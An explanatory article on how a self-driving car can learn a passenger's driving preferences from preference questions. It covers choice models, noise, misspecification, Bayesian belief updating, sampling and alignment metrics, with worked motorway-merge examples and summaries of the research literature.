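# How a self-driving car can learn a passenger's preferences by choosing which questions to ask

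## Why a self-driving car would ask its passenger

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for finding out what a person wants from a machine. The machine shows the person a few things it could do, the person picks the one they like best, and after a number of these choices the machine has an estimate of what the person cares about. Roboticists have tried this on simulated swimmers, ball-tossing robots and lunar landers as well as on cars. In a car, the estimate covers how fast and how smoothly the person wants it to drive, and how far it should stay from other traffic.

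Safety rules leave many driving choices open. Suppose a car is joining a motorway while another car comes up in the lane it has to enter. It can accelerate and merge ahead of the other car, or slow down and merge behind it. The safety rule requires a distance of at least 25 metres from every other vehicle. If the car merges ahead, it covers 250 metres in ten seconds and comes no closer than 30 metres to any other vehicle. If it merges behind, it covers 220 metres in the same time and comes no closer than 50 metres. Both merges satisfy the rule, so the rule doesn't determine which one the car should choose.

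Preferences about driving style vary between passengers, and one passenger's can change from trip to trip. One person quoted in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) wanted to be able to tell the car to hurry, even if the ride was less comfortable, and on another day to drive smoothly because an elderly or pregnant passenger was on board. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) expected the question of style to arise as soon as cars could drive safely. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, they explained that some people value efficiency and don't mind being close to other cars, while others want a long gap in front of them.

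### Putting a number on a drive

Each of the two merges is a trajectory, meaning one complete short drive. Engineers write a trajectory as a starting state (the positions and speeds of the car and surrounding traffic) and the sequence of steering and speed commands that follows. A feature is a number that sums up one aspect of a trajectory. The example has two, progress and the smallest gap to another car, both in metres. *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, from Stanford's ILIAD robotics group, lists others, such as speed and how well the car lines up with its lane.

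Reward weights are the numbers that say how much a person cares about each feature. The usual assumption is that the person's overall liking for a drive, its reward, is a weighted sum:

reward = (progress weight × progress) + (gap weight × gap)

Two passengers with different weights then rank the same two merges differently.

| | Progress | Smallest gap | Reward with weights 1 and 1 | Reward with weights 1 and 2 |
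|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 250 m | 30 m | 280 | 310 |
| Merge behind | 220 m | 50 m | 270 | 320 |

The car can see the features. It cannot see the weights, and they are what it has to learn. A preference question is the means: the car shows a person two or more trajectories and the person picks the preferred one. If the passenger picks the merge behind, then 20 extra metres of gap are worth more to them than 30 extra metres of progress, so their gap weight must be more than one and a half times their progress weight. (People make mistakes, so in practice the car treats an answer as evidence and not as proof.)

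The weighted sum is a simplification, and not a very good one in this raw form. It gives widening the gap from 30 to 50 metres the same value as widening it from 130 to 150, though nobody would notice the second change. Engineers can fix this by choosing features that level off at large distances, and the ILIAD researchers point out that a neural network could supply the features instead.

The car asks its passenger for a choice rather than a mark out of ten because Stanford ILIAD researchers doubt that people can give such marks reliably or precisely. They cite older work in psychology as evidence that people compare things fairly reliably when there are few options.

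### Writing the weights by hand

An engineer could set the weights without asking the passenger. Most research on training cars by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, has relied on hand-written rewards. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted the components of these rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. These goals conflict, and the review found no intuitive guidelines for balancing them by hand. The best weights may also change with the manoeuvre. Nine of the reward functions reviewed left out comfort.

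Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took published reward functions and computed the score of two simple drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination; in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. This can happen when a designer penalizes the car a little for every second it stands still, because those penalties eventually add up to more than the one-off penalty for a collision. Only one of the nine functions came from a racing game, where crashes matter less. The designers of eight of these systems also told Knox and colleagues that they had arrived at their rewards by trial and error. They trained the car, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and trained it again.

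A car that rules out collisions with hard limits, as in the merge above, would avoid the crash problem but would still have to account for differences in taste. Knox and colleagues could test those reward functions because practically everyone agrees that staying parked is better than crashing. People don't agree in the same way about whether to merge ahead or behind. Even the perfect weights for the average passenger would produce the same merge for a passenger who is late and one who is nervous.

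### Copying the passenger's own driving

A more personal approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to let the passenger drive for a while and work out which weights would make that driving the best available. A few minutes at the wheel yield a great deal of data. Even Basu, whose doctoral dissertation *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* argues for asking questions, concedes that a simple preference answer is far less informative. But the method only makes sense if people want to be driven the way they drive.

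Basu and colleagues tested that assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile track with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slowing car or turning left at a light. On a later date, they rode as passengers while the simulated car performed six of those tasks, grouped into four tests. The car did each test in four styles: aggressive, defensive, the participant's own, and another participant's. The passengers rated every ride for comfort, safety, similarity to their own driving, and how much they would want it for everyday use.

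None of the participants knew that one of the four driving styles was their own. In a pilot study, people had recognised their own driving by the simulator's quirks (one remembered stopping too early because the brake was tight). To prevent this, the researchers changed the scenery and the surrounding cars, shuffled the tasks and the styles, altered the feel of the brake and steering, and smoothed out some of the sideways wobble. They compared styles using a defensiveness score, computed from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns.

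Participants preferred a driving style significantly more defensive than their own (p = .012), but believed they were choosing their own. On each test, between 80 and 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they thought closest to their own, and the defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs. Yet 46 to 67 per cent, depending on the test, failed to identify their own driving, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only .40. After a replay of their own lane change, one participant complained that the car had left more room than they would have.

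A study of 15 students is weak evidence on its own. Nine of them preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four tests, which is an easy criterion to meet. The significance test treated each person's choices on the separate tests as separate data points, though one person's choices are hardly independent. The preference for more defensive driving was significant on only two of the tests, and on the first test it went the other way, because several participants already drove more cautiously than the defensive car. Participants could choose among only four styles, so the results don't show what they would ideally have wanted. The high correlation between "I like this" and "this is how I drive" may also be partly due to people claiming whichever ride they enjoyed as their own style.

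In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) report a similar result from a larger and more realistic experiment. They secretly recorded how people drove on a simulated country road, then drove them along it in a simulator that moves and tilts. Ten of the 42 volunteers dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 rated the replay of their own driving 7.1 out of 10 for comfort on average, against 8.4 for a passive style with gentler acceleration and more room for oncoming trucks. Only 18 per cent clearly recognised the replay as their own driving.

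Surveys give somewhat different results. In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (2021), Craig and Nojoumian asked 352 people how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to drive in the same situations. They scored both sets of answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average was 0.482 for the respondents' own driving and 0.381 for the car, so overall these people also wanted a car that drove more cautiously than they did. Among those who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, however, the two scores did not differ significantly, and Craig and Nojoumian conclude that such people want a car that drives as they do. In a follow-up with 157 respondents in the United States, Germany and Panama, *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Tolbert and Nojoumian also found that people generally wanted a more conservative car, and that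 those with more trust in AI wanted one that drove more like them.

The survey conflicts less with the simulator studies than it seems to, because it measures how people believe they drive, which Basu's participants often got wrong. Basu and colleagues also found a close match between the style people thought was their own and the style they wanted. A survey can reach hundreds of people and show what they expect before they have ever ridden in a self-driving car, and how those expectations vary with trust. It can't show whether people would like a car that copied their actual driving, but researchers can test this in a simulator by recording the driving and playing it back.

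A person's own driving may be a reasonable first guess at how they want to be driven, and a car can combine it with questions, but it is unreliable as the only source. Some passengers don't drive at all. For those who do, Craig and Nojoumian suggest something like copying their driving and toning it down a little, but nobody knows by how much, or even whether the correction always goes in the same direction, since it reversed on Basu's first test. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites studies on both sides and calls the research inconclusive.

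Schwager and colleagues, most of them at Porsche, built a system that controls only the car's speed and learns from drivers' corrections. Whenever a driver pressed a pedal, the software moved its planned speed on that stretch of road about halfway towards what the driver had done. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time during which a driver's adjustment was in force fell from about 55 to 23 per cent. Everyone drove the ordinary version first, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. This approach looks promising for a car with a driver in it. But a passenger in the back of a robotaxi has no pedals, and a correction can only come after the car has begun to do something unwelcome, whereas the car can ask a question beforehand.

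### How much one answer can tell

Passengers will not put up with many questions. Even the robotaxi study participants who wanted to talk to the car about its driving had limits, and one warned that "it shouldn't be like filling out a questionnaire before every ride". The car therefore needs to learn as much as it can from each answer, and there is a strict limit on how much it can learn from one.

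The ceiling comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty by a quantity called entropy, in units called bits. For a coin that lands heads with probability p,

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit, the most that anything with two outcomes can have. If a coin lands heads 95 times in 100, tails gives about 4.3 bits of information because it is surprising, while heads gives only 0.07 bits because it is expected. The coin's entropy is the average of these two values, weighted by how often each side comes up, which is about 0.29 bits.

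To the car, the answer to a two-way preference question is like one of these coins. If the car thinks the passenger is equally likely to pick the merge ahead or the merge behind, it can learn up to 1 bit from the answer. If it is already 95 per cent sure, it can expect to learn at most 0.29 bits. The car learns nothing from some questions. For example, if it offers the merge ahead against a clumsier one that covers only 220 metres and still comes within 30 metres of another car, anyone who cares at all about progress will pick the first, whatever their other weights.

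Suppose the car starts with 1,000 equally plausible sets of weights. Identifying the right one takes about 10 bits of information, so the car needs at least ten questions on average, even if the passenger never errs and every question splits the remaining candidates in half. If each answer provided only 0.29 bits, it would need about 35. Picking questions at random risks including many uninformative ones, so the ILIAD group and others have the car choose each question based on the answers so far.

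However, one bit is only the most the car can learn from an answer, and an answer can be hard to predict without being informative. If two merges differ by only half a metre, a passenger will choose between them more or less at random. The car can't predict the choice, so the answer's entropy is close to one bit, but the car learns almost nothing about the passenger's weights from it.

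## How people answer, and what happens when the model of them is wrong

A car can only learn from a passenger's choice if it assumes something about how choices depend on reward weights. Researchers use a choice model, which gives the probability of each answer for a person with given weights. Using probabilities allows for mistakes. If the car assumed that people always pick the drive with the higher reward, a single mistake would permanently rule out the passenger's true weights.

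### The standard choice model

Almost everyone in this field uses the same model. The chance that a person picks a particular drive is

P(drive) = exp(reward of that drive) / sum of exp(reward) over all the drives shown

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. This is the softmax model. With only two drives, whose rewards are R₁ and R₂, it goes by the name Bradley–Terry and simplifies to

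P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

In this model, the chance that a person picks one drive over another depends only on the difference in reward between them. If the two drives are equally good, the chance of picking the first is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 if the first is better by 1, and to 0.95 if it is better by 3. People therefore pick the worse drive more often when the rewards are closer.

The psychologists Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard proposed the rule in the 1950s, and economists use it too. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes it as routine in robotics. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) reports that it has led to successful reward learning from the answers of both people and AI models that interpret images and text. That is a good practical argument for the rule, though a method can recover useful weights even if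 its choice model describes people badly.

Two imaginary passengers show how the model works. The hurried passenger has weights of 2 on progress and 1 on the gap to other cars; the cautious passenger has weights of 1 and 2. Progress and gap are now in units of ten metres, because in single metres the model would treat nearly every answer as a certainty. Each passenger answers three questions:

| Question | First drive compared with second | Hurried passenger picks first | Cautious passenger picks first |
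|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.1 progress, −0.1 gap | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| B | +3 progress, −3 gap | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| C | +2 progress, +2 gap | 0.998 | 0.998 |

In question A, the first drive gets one metre further than the second but comes one metre closer to another car. The hurried passenger gains 2 × 0.1 from the progress and loses 1 × 0.1 from the smaller gap. The net difference is only 0.1, so this passenger picks almost at random, as does the cautious one. Question B trades 30 metres of progress against 30 metres of gap. The difference is now 3, in opposite directions for the two passengers, so they nearly always disagree. In question C, the first drive is better on both counts, so both passengers pick it. Only question B gives the car much information about which passenger is on board.

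The motorway merge falls in between. Merging ahead gains 30 metres of progress and gives up 20 metres of gap, so the hurried passenger chooses it with probability 0.98 and the cautious one with probability 0.27.

### Noise and indifference

Some people answer more carefully than others. To allow for this, researchers multiply the rewards by a noise parameter, β:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(R₂ − R₁)))

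The name is slightly confusing because a higher β means less noise, and some papers call it the rationality coefficient instead. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either drive, and as β grows, their choices approach perfect consistency. The table above assumes β = 1. The hurried passenger would pick the first drive in question B with probability 0.57 at β = 0.1 and 0.998 at β = 2.

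Doubling β has the same effect as doubling all the weights, so answers alone can't separate the two, and researchers have to fix one of them. Bıyık and colleagues give their simulated users weight vectors of length one. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), which still uses Bradley–Terry for its noisy answers, rescales the rewards of its simulated people until the average preference probability is 0.9. This makes the noise comparable across tasks.

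The standard model also forces a choice on people who see no difference worth mentioning, as most would in question A. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add a third answer, "about equal", and a threshold δ, which represents the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₂ − R₁))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R₁ − R₂))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

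The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting δ to zero gives the standard model. The threshold is soft, so "about equal" is always a possible answer, but it becomes less likely the further apart the drives are. With δ = 1, the value used in most of the paper's simulations, the hurried passenger would answer "about equal" to question A 46 per cent of the time, to B 10 per cent and to C 0.6 per cent.

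The cautious passenger would say "about equal" exactly as often, so the answer doesn't help the car tell these two apart. But a passenger with equal weights of 1.5 would give that answer to question B 46 per cent of the time, so it would suggest someone between the two extremes. Bıyık and colleagues found that learning improved in three of four simulated tasks, including one with a car, when the software used these answers instead of discarding them.

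### Judging a drive by more than its total

Under the standard model, people compare only the total reward collected during each drive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using the example of two clips. In one, a fast car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet. The second includes a penalty for the scrape, but most people would surely prefer it.

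Their alternative is that people judge how far the driving fell short of the best that was possible:

shortfall = best total available at the start − (reward collected in the clip + best total still available at the end)

They call this shortfall regret, though in this field the word usually means the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. The car that escapes with a scrape has a shortfall of zero, since that was the best possible outcome from its position. The car heading for the wall has a large shortfall. The rest of the model stays the same, with people choosing by a softmax over shortfalls, so they are more likely to pick the option with the smaller shortfall.

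To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them to steer a delivery van around a grid. Every move cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep cost 50. The participants compared pairs of short clips. Because the participants had been told what everything was worth, the researchers could compute the totals and the shortfalls and see which better predicted the answers. They excluded people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

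The shortfall model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the standard model and 0.69 for coin-tossing (lower is better). This means the shortfall model gave the answers people chose a typical probability of about 0.57, compared with about 0.54 for the standard model. The difference is real but modest, and neither model predicted people well. The models differed more in what they learned from the answers. The shortfall model more often led to near-optimal driving of the van with between about 18 and 90 answers, though both models always did with 180 or more.

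How much this matters for a car depends on which clips it shows. Knox and colleagues note that the two models make the same predictions if both drives begin in the same situation, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. A preference question usually meets the first condition but may well fail the second, because the car is still on the motorway after a ten-second merge. Suppose merging behind leaves the car stuck behind a slow lorry, and the cautious passenger thinks a clear road is worth 3 units of reward. They would then pick the merge ahead with probability 0.88, whereas the standard model predicts 0.27. The car would therefore mistake a cautious passenger for a hurried one. Showing each drive until the situation resolves, or adding a feature for the traffic ahead when the clip ends, would avoid much of this problem.

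People can also be mistaken about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as judging a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect to follow, even if that expectation is wrong. In a small computed example, two simulated people shared a goal but held different beliefs about their surroundings, and the method recovered the same goal from both sets of choices. So the car may still learn the preferences of a passenger who wrongly expects the lorry to pull over, provided that its model allows for such expectations.

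It often does surprisingly little harm if a system assumes that people compare options by total reward when they actually judge how far each option falls short of the best possible. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that such a system learns how much worse each action is than the best available one, then treats that as a reward. If it has learned this perfectly, the best behaviour stays the same, because the best action in every situation scores zero and all others score less. When learning was imperfect, treating the learned numbers as a reward instead of using them correctly made a difference in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs.

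The harm in those runs came from a bias towards either ending the task or never ending it. If small errors make a loop of actions appear to give a small net reward, the system will repeat it indefinitely. The researchers could reduce the bias by including clips that continue, at zero reward, after the task is over. This is reassuring for simple grids, but less so for a car that must apply what it has learned to other roads. The passenger's weights should stay the same from road to road, but how an action compares with the best alternative depends on the surrounding traffic.

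Another response is to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tried three ways of making people's answers fit a chosen preference model more closely: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to apply it, and rewording the question. The first requires knowing the reward in advance, so it is only a proof of concept. Rewording also helped, but its effect was significant only for some combinations of model and setting. Few passengers would accept training, but a car could easily ask "Which ten seconds would you rather sit through?" or "Which was the better decision?", depending on which model it uses.

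### Noise that varies

Many systems leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fix it at some other value by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating β is much worse than underestimating it.

The evidence includes proofs as well as simulations. If a person never errs, their true reward remains among the best explanations of their answers whatever β the system assumes. A low β therefore does little harm when the person is careful, beyond requiring some extra questions. A higher β makes the system more confident after each answer. But if the person makes a mistake, the probability that the model assigns to that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as β rises.

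Suppose the cautious passenger is on the phone and answers with β = 0.1. They will then pick the wrong drive in question B 43 times in 100. A car that assumes β = 1, and starts by treating the two passengers as equally likely, will assign a probability of 95 per cent to one of them after a single answer. After five questions like B, it would still assign at least 95 per cent to the wrong passenger 36 times in 100. A car that assumed β = 0.1 would assign only 57 per cent after the first answer. Right answers are slightly more common than wrong ones, so enough questions would correct the error, but a passenger on the phone is unlikely to answer many.

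Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β from data. In a calibration phase, they told people (or simulated people) what to care about, collected their answers, and found the β that best fitted those answers. They then used that β to learn an unknown reward. When the simulated answers were very noisy, this worked much better than assuming β = 1. It also helped with some systematic biases in simulated demonstrations, such as short-sightedness, but not with excessive optimism.

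The benefit of fitting β is less clear for preference questions. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped when they demonstrated a task with deliberately slippery controls, but made little difference when they compared two trajectories, because they were already answering almost perfectly. In simulation, calibration also took 20 answers to prepare for five real ones, which isn't worthwhile in a car. A manufacturer could instead calibrate on volunteers and set β somewhat low for everyone else.

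The car can also learn about the noise as it asks questions. Bıyık and colleagues treat β and the threshold δ as unknowns to learn together with the weights. They tested this for δ with 100 simulated users whose thresholds lay between 0 and 2. Results were best when the threshold was known in advance, but offering "about equal" beat forcing a choice even when it wasn't. The exact calculation is slow because it needs a separate set of sampled weights for every candidate threshold, so they used a faster approximation that is directed partly at learning the threshold for its own sake.

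A single β for each person still leaves out differences between questions. The standard model predicts that the hurried passenger will find question B exactly as easy as a choice in which the first drive gains 15 metres of progress and gives up nothing, because both differences in reward are 3. That seems unlikely, and other models allow for the difficulty of comparing very different options. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which deals with language models, varies β with the context so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less. A car could similarly give less weight to answers given in heavy traffic, but it would first need evidence of when its passengers answer badly.

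### Options that resemble each other

The softmax model also treats every option as a separate alternative. If there are two equally good routes round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the model predicts that half of people will go left. Adding two more routes on the right, nearly identical to the existing one there, lowers that prediction to a quarter, although the left-hand route hasn't changed.

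In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this with an online study. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5 per cent went left. Another group of 37 people chose between the same left route and three routes on the right that were similar to each other. The standard model predicted that 23 per cent would go left, but 41 per cent did.

Their own model, LESS, divides the weight of each option by how much it resembles the options available:

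P(option) is proportional to exp(reward) / (sum of its similarity to every option, itself included)

Three near-copies then share roughly the probability of one. LESS predicted that 47.5 per cent would go left, which does not differ significantly from 41 per cent. But with 37 people, the test could have missed a fairly large error, and the true figure may lie between the two predictions. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the others.

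This objection doesn't apply to questions with two drives, such as Questions A, B and C. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the two divisors are equal and cancel out, and LESS gives the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry. The objection would fully apply if a car showed four drives, three of them gentle variations on merging behind.

The problem is even worse for demonstrations, in which a person implicitly chooses among all possible trajectories. Bobu and colleagues show that the standard model learns too little from a demonstration with many near-copies and too much from an unusual one. In one simulated case, it gave almost no weight to two demonstrations that passed close to an obstacle and inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to stay away from it. This happened to be correct, but if the unusual demonstrations had been the ones that passed close by, the model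 would have been just as confident and wrong. However, the standard model gave more consistent results than LESS when the researchers pooled demonstrations from 12 people teaching a robot arm.

### How far off the weights can be

No choice model will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly errors in the learned weights grow with errors in the model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this for demonstrations. Its first result is that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions and any model of the person, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the one the system infers. The squared error can exceed half of the largest possible value.

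The proof needs a very odd person, however. This person departs from the model only in a tiny range around the very actions that the system happened to observe. Real people's habits don't depend on what a researcher has recorded, and Hong and colleagues regard the case as unlikely in practice. Their second result excludes it by requiring that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downwards, everywhere and by at least some amount c, as the reward weights vary. Then

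average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average error of the model

where the model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Halving the error of the model halves the bound.

When the data hardly distinguish one set of weights from another, c is small, and even a slightly wrong model allows a large error. The theorem concerns demonstrations, but something similar should hold for preference questions. Both passengers answer question A almost at random, so a small unmodelled habit, such as favouring whichever drive comes first, could easily outweigh what the answers reveal about their weights, though the same habit would hardly matter in question B.

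Hong and colleagues also ran experiments, in which the error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the model of the person improved. In one, ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a game, and most underestimated gravity. The researchers trained software to imitate these players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The only unknown was the position of the landing pad, which is much easier to infer than a set of driving preferences.

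*Human irrationality* (2021) compares a system that knows which bias a simulated person has with one that assumes the standard noisy model, both in abstract tasks and in a simulated car. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a small reward because they can't see a larger one further off, and a system using the standard model infers that they don't want the larger one. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' more optimistic result, because their bound guarantees a small error in the reward only when the error in the model is small, and mistaking short-sightedness for random noise is a large error.

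Asking more questions does not correct this kind of error. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but suppose the cautious passenger keeps choosing the merge ahead because of slow lorries, which the car's features don't include. If each answer counts as much as one to question B, it multiplies the odds in favour of "hurried" by about 20, so after three answers the odds are about 8,000 to 1. Learning β along with the weights wouldn't help, because the answers are consistent with a hurried passenger who makes no mistakes, so the car would conclude that there was little noise. The calibration used by Ghosal and colleagues takes more effort, but it would help here. If the car had asked the passenger to judge some drives by stated priorities, the choices that depended on lorries would have looked like errors, and the car would have learned to trust the answers less.

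## The car's belief about what a passenger wants

After a few answers, a car still can't be certain of its passenger's weights, but some weights have become more plausible than others. The car keeps track of this in its belief, a probability distribution over the possible weights. The belief before an answer is called the prior and the belief after it the posterior. Bayes' rule turns one into the other:

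posterior probability of the weights ∝ prior probability of the weights × probability of the answer given those weights

The last factor comes from the choice model. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the car multiplies the two factors for every set of weights, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the passenger is either the hurried or the cautious one, and the car starts at even odds. It asks question A, which offers one metre of extra progress for one metre less gap, and the passenger picks the first drive. The hurried passenger would do that with probability 0.525 and the cautious one with probability 0.475, so

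P(hurried) = (0.5 × 0.525) / (0.5 × 0.525 + 0.5 × 0.475) = 0.525

The car has learned almost nothing. If it had asked question B, where 30 metres are at stake each way, the same answer would have taken the probability to 0.953.

| Question | P(hurried) if the passenger picks the first drive | P(hurried) if the passenger picks the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| B | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
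| Motorway merge (ahead or behind) | 0.785 | 0.024 |

The two answers to one question can be unequally strong evidence. In the motorway merge, merging ahead is only moderate evidence of hurry, because a cautious passenger also chooses it about a quarter of the time. A hurried passenger almost never chooses to merge behind, so that answer leaves little doubt that the passenger is cautious.

Each answer multiplies the car's odds that the passenger is hurried. Picking the first drive in question B multiplies them by 20, while picking the first drive in question A multiplies them by only 1.1, so it would take about 30 such answers to A to match one to B. But a hurried passenger would pick the second drive in question A nearly half the time, and most of the answers would cancel out, so the car would need about 600 questions like A to expect as much evidence as that one answer to B provides.

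Multiplying in this way assumes that answers are independent of each other once the weights are fixed. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption. If the car asked question B five times in a row, most passengers would remember their first answer and repeat it, but the car would count the five answers as separate pieces of evidence.

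Ellis and colleagues start with an uninformative prior, which favours no weights over others, and note that a designer could instead use knowledge of the task or data from demonstrations. A prior should give some probability to unusual preferences, because weights that start with zero probability can never gain any, whatever the passenger answers.

### From two passengers to every possible one

Real passengers don't come in two types, so the belief has to cover a continuous range of weights. Researchers first have to fix the scale of the weights, because larger weights affect choices in the same way as less noise. If they allow only weight vectors of length one, the hurried passenger's weights of 2 and 1 become 0.89 and 0.45, and the cautious passenger's become 0.45 and 0.89. Setting the noise parameter β to 2.24 restores the original choice probabilities. With two features, the only unknown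 is then an angle, which is 27 degrees for the hurried passenger and 63 degrees for the cautious one.

The features need a common scale too, or a weight of 0.5 on speed would mean something different from a weight of 0.5 on lane position. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues rescale the features so that they all vary by the same amount over drives with random steering and speed commands.

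If the prior and the measurement errors both follow bell curves, the posterior is also a bell curve, and two numbers describe it. The softmax model's posterior has no such simple form. Each answer multiplies the belief by another S-shaped curve, so after ten answers the belief is a product of ten such curves, each facing a different direction. The car can easily calculate the height of this product for any particular weights, but to turn heights into probabilities it has to divide by the total over all weights, and no formula gives that total.

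With two features, the car could just check every degree of the circle. But a driving simulation often has five features, which leaves four unknowns after fixing the length, and a grid with 100 values for each would have 100 million points. Researchers therefore represent the belief by a collection of samples, sets of weights that occur in proportion to their probability. A standard way to draw them is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

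1. Start from any weights of length one.
2. Propose new weights by taking a small random step from the current ones.
3. For both the current and the proposed weights, multiply the prior by the probability of every answer so far. Divide the proposed result by the current one.
4. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the proposed weights. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay put if the move fails.
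5. Record the current weights, even if they haven't changed, and return to step 2.

The troublesome total cancels out of the ratio in step 3 because it is the same in the numerator and the denominator. The ratio is this simple only if a step from one set of weights to another is as likely as the step back.

The two passengers show why the algorithm works. Suppose the passenger has picked the first drive in question B, and the algorithm always proposes switching to the other passenger. It always moves from "cautious" to "hurried", because "hurried" explains the answer better, and it moves back with probability 0.047 / 0.953, or about 0.05. It therefore records "hurried" about 20 times for every "cautious", or 95.3 per cent of the time, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives.

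With continuous weights, the algorithm moves gradually through the possible values instead of jumping between two points. Researchers usually discard the early part of the run, which depends on the starting point, and may keep only every tenth or hundredth sample after that because neighbouring ones are similar. The car can then make predictions from its belief by averaging over the samples. If 95 of 100 samples were hurried passengers and five were cautious, it would predict a merge ahead with probability 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.94.

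Sampling is easiest when the belief has a single peak. If there are several, a sampler that takes small steps can spend its whole run on one peak and miss another. *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a log-concave distribution for its simulated car. The logarithm of such a distribution never curves upwards, so the distribution can't have two separate peaks. The softmax model is also log-concave when rewards are weighted sums.

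### Measuring how close the belief is

In simulations, researchers know the true weights and can check the belief against them. The usual measure is the alignment score, the average cosine similarity between the sampled weights and the true ones:

alignment = average over the samples of (sampled weights · true weights) / (length of sampled × length of true)

The dot means multiplying the two weights for each feature and adding up the results. The score is 1 if every sample points in the true direction. It averages about 0 if the belief contains no information about that direction, provided weights can be negative as well as positive.

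Cosine similarity can make a car's belief look more accurate than it is. The similarity between the hurried and the cautious passenger is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 0.8, so a car that is certain it has the wrong one of the two still scores 0.8. A car that considers the two equally likely scores 0.9 before it asks any questions.

A more serious problem, raised by Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, is that alignment doesn't show how well the robot will behave. In their example, a vehicle trades path length against jerky movement, and the user gives each a weight of 0.5. One estimate puts the weights at 0.4 and 0.6, and another puts them at 0.6 and 0.4. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. On one route, acting on the first estimate reduces the user's reward by 0.08 units, and acting on the second reduces it by 0.52. When the destination changes, the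 first reduces it by 0.17 and the second doesn't reduce it at all.

They also prove that for any alignment short of 1, however close, there is no limit to how much reward the user could lose. This is less alarming than it sounds. The proof needs trajectories whose features can differ without limit, and when they can't, a simple bound holds:

lost reward ≤ length of (true weights − learned weights) × length of (features of the best drive − features of the chosen drive)

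The bound follows because, under the learned weights, the chosen drive must score at least as high as the passenger's best one. With an alignment of 0.98 and weights of length one, the first factor is 0.2. The two motorway merges differ by 3 units of progress and 2 of gap, so the second factor is 3.6, and the passenger can lose at most 0.72. A hurried passenger loses 1.8 on the same scale if the car merges behind.

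Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured the correlation between alignment and reward. In a simple driving simulator with four features, they drew random weights for both users and estimates, and computed the correlation separately for each user and traffic situation. It averaged 0.45 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Because the estimates were random, many were far worse than what a car would learn from a sensible series of questions, and the correlation among good estimates could be different. Still, the wide range is a reason to distrust small differences in alignment between two methods.

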